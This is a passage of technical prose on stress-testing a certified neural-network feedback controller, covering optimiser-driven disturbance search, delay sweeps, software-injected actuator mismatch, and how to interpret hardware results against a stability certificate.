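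In the one-neuron loop, for example, suppose the disturbance can be up to 1.5 in size, which is above the limit of 1.30. If a simulator picks +1.5 or −1.5 at random every 0.1 seconds, the disturbances mostly cancel, and the state typically stays within about 0.24 of the target. The state diverges only after many seconds of disturbances in nearly the same direction, which random choices almost never produce. An optimiser finds this divergence at once, because raising the disturbance at any moment raises the final state.

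The same kind of search works for Δ. The engineer can represent Δ as a gain β followed by an adjustable delay or phase shift, so that it has the largest allowed gain at every frequency. An optimiser then varies this delay or phase shift and the starting state to maximise V at the end of the run. If the set allows time-varying blocks, the search should also include sign changes over time.

A search that finds no failures is informative only if it can find failures where they exist. With a motor error of gain 0.3, the one-neuron loop can fail from starting states beyond 2.03, just outside the certified region |x| ≤ 2. A good search should therefore find a diverging run from 2.04, with the motor at 70%, and none from inside the region.

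In a delay sweep, the tester raises the delay step by step and records how fast the state returns to equilibrium. This decay rate matters more than whether the run converged.

| Constant delay in the one-neuron loop | Decay rate near the target |
|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 1.0 per second |
| 0.40 s | 0.17 per second |
| 0.435 s | 0 |

Recording only whether the loop converges would miss the difference between the first two rows. The decay rates give a warning before the loop becomes unstable, which is useful when a failure would damage the hardware. The sweep should also include delays that vary during the run, since the one-neuron loop can fail under a varying delay that never exceeds 0.43 seconds.

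On hardware, the engineer can add the mismatch in software, between the network and the actuator. A buffer delays commands, a low-pass filter imitates a slower motor, and multiplying commands by 0.7 imitates a weaker one. The real actuator adds its own delay and lag, so the engineer has to measure those first. If the end-to-end delay is 58 milliseconds and the certificate covers 80, the engineer can add one 20-millisecond sample of delay, for a total of 78, and stay within the certified range.

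| Result of the hardware test | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Unstable, measured mismatch inside the certified set | The model, the proof or the measurement is wrong |
| Stable, mismatch inside the set | Consistent with the certificate, but no proof |
| Stable, mismatch outside the set | The certificate is conservative for this mismatch |
| Unstable, mismatch outside the set | An upper limit on what any certificate could cover |

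A hardware demonstration without measurements of latency and actuator error fits none of these rows. The number of runs also matters. If 100 independent runs all succeed, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of runs would fail when mismatches are drawn the same way as in the test.
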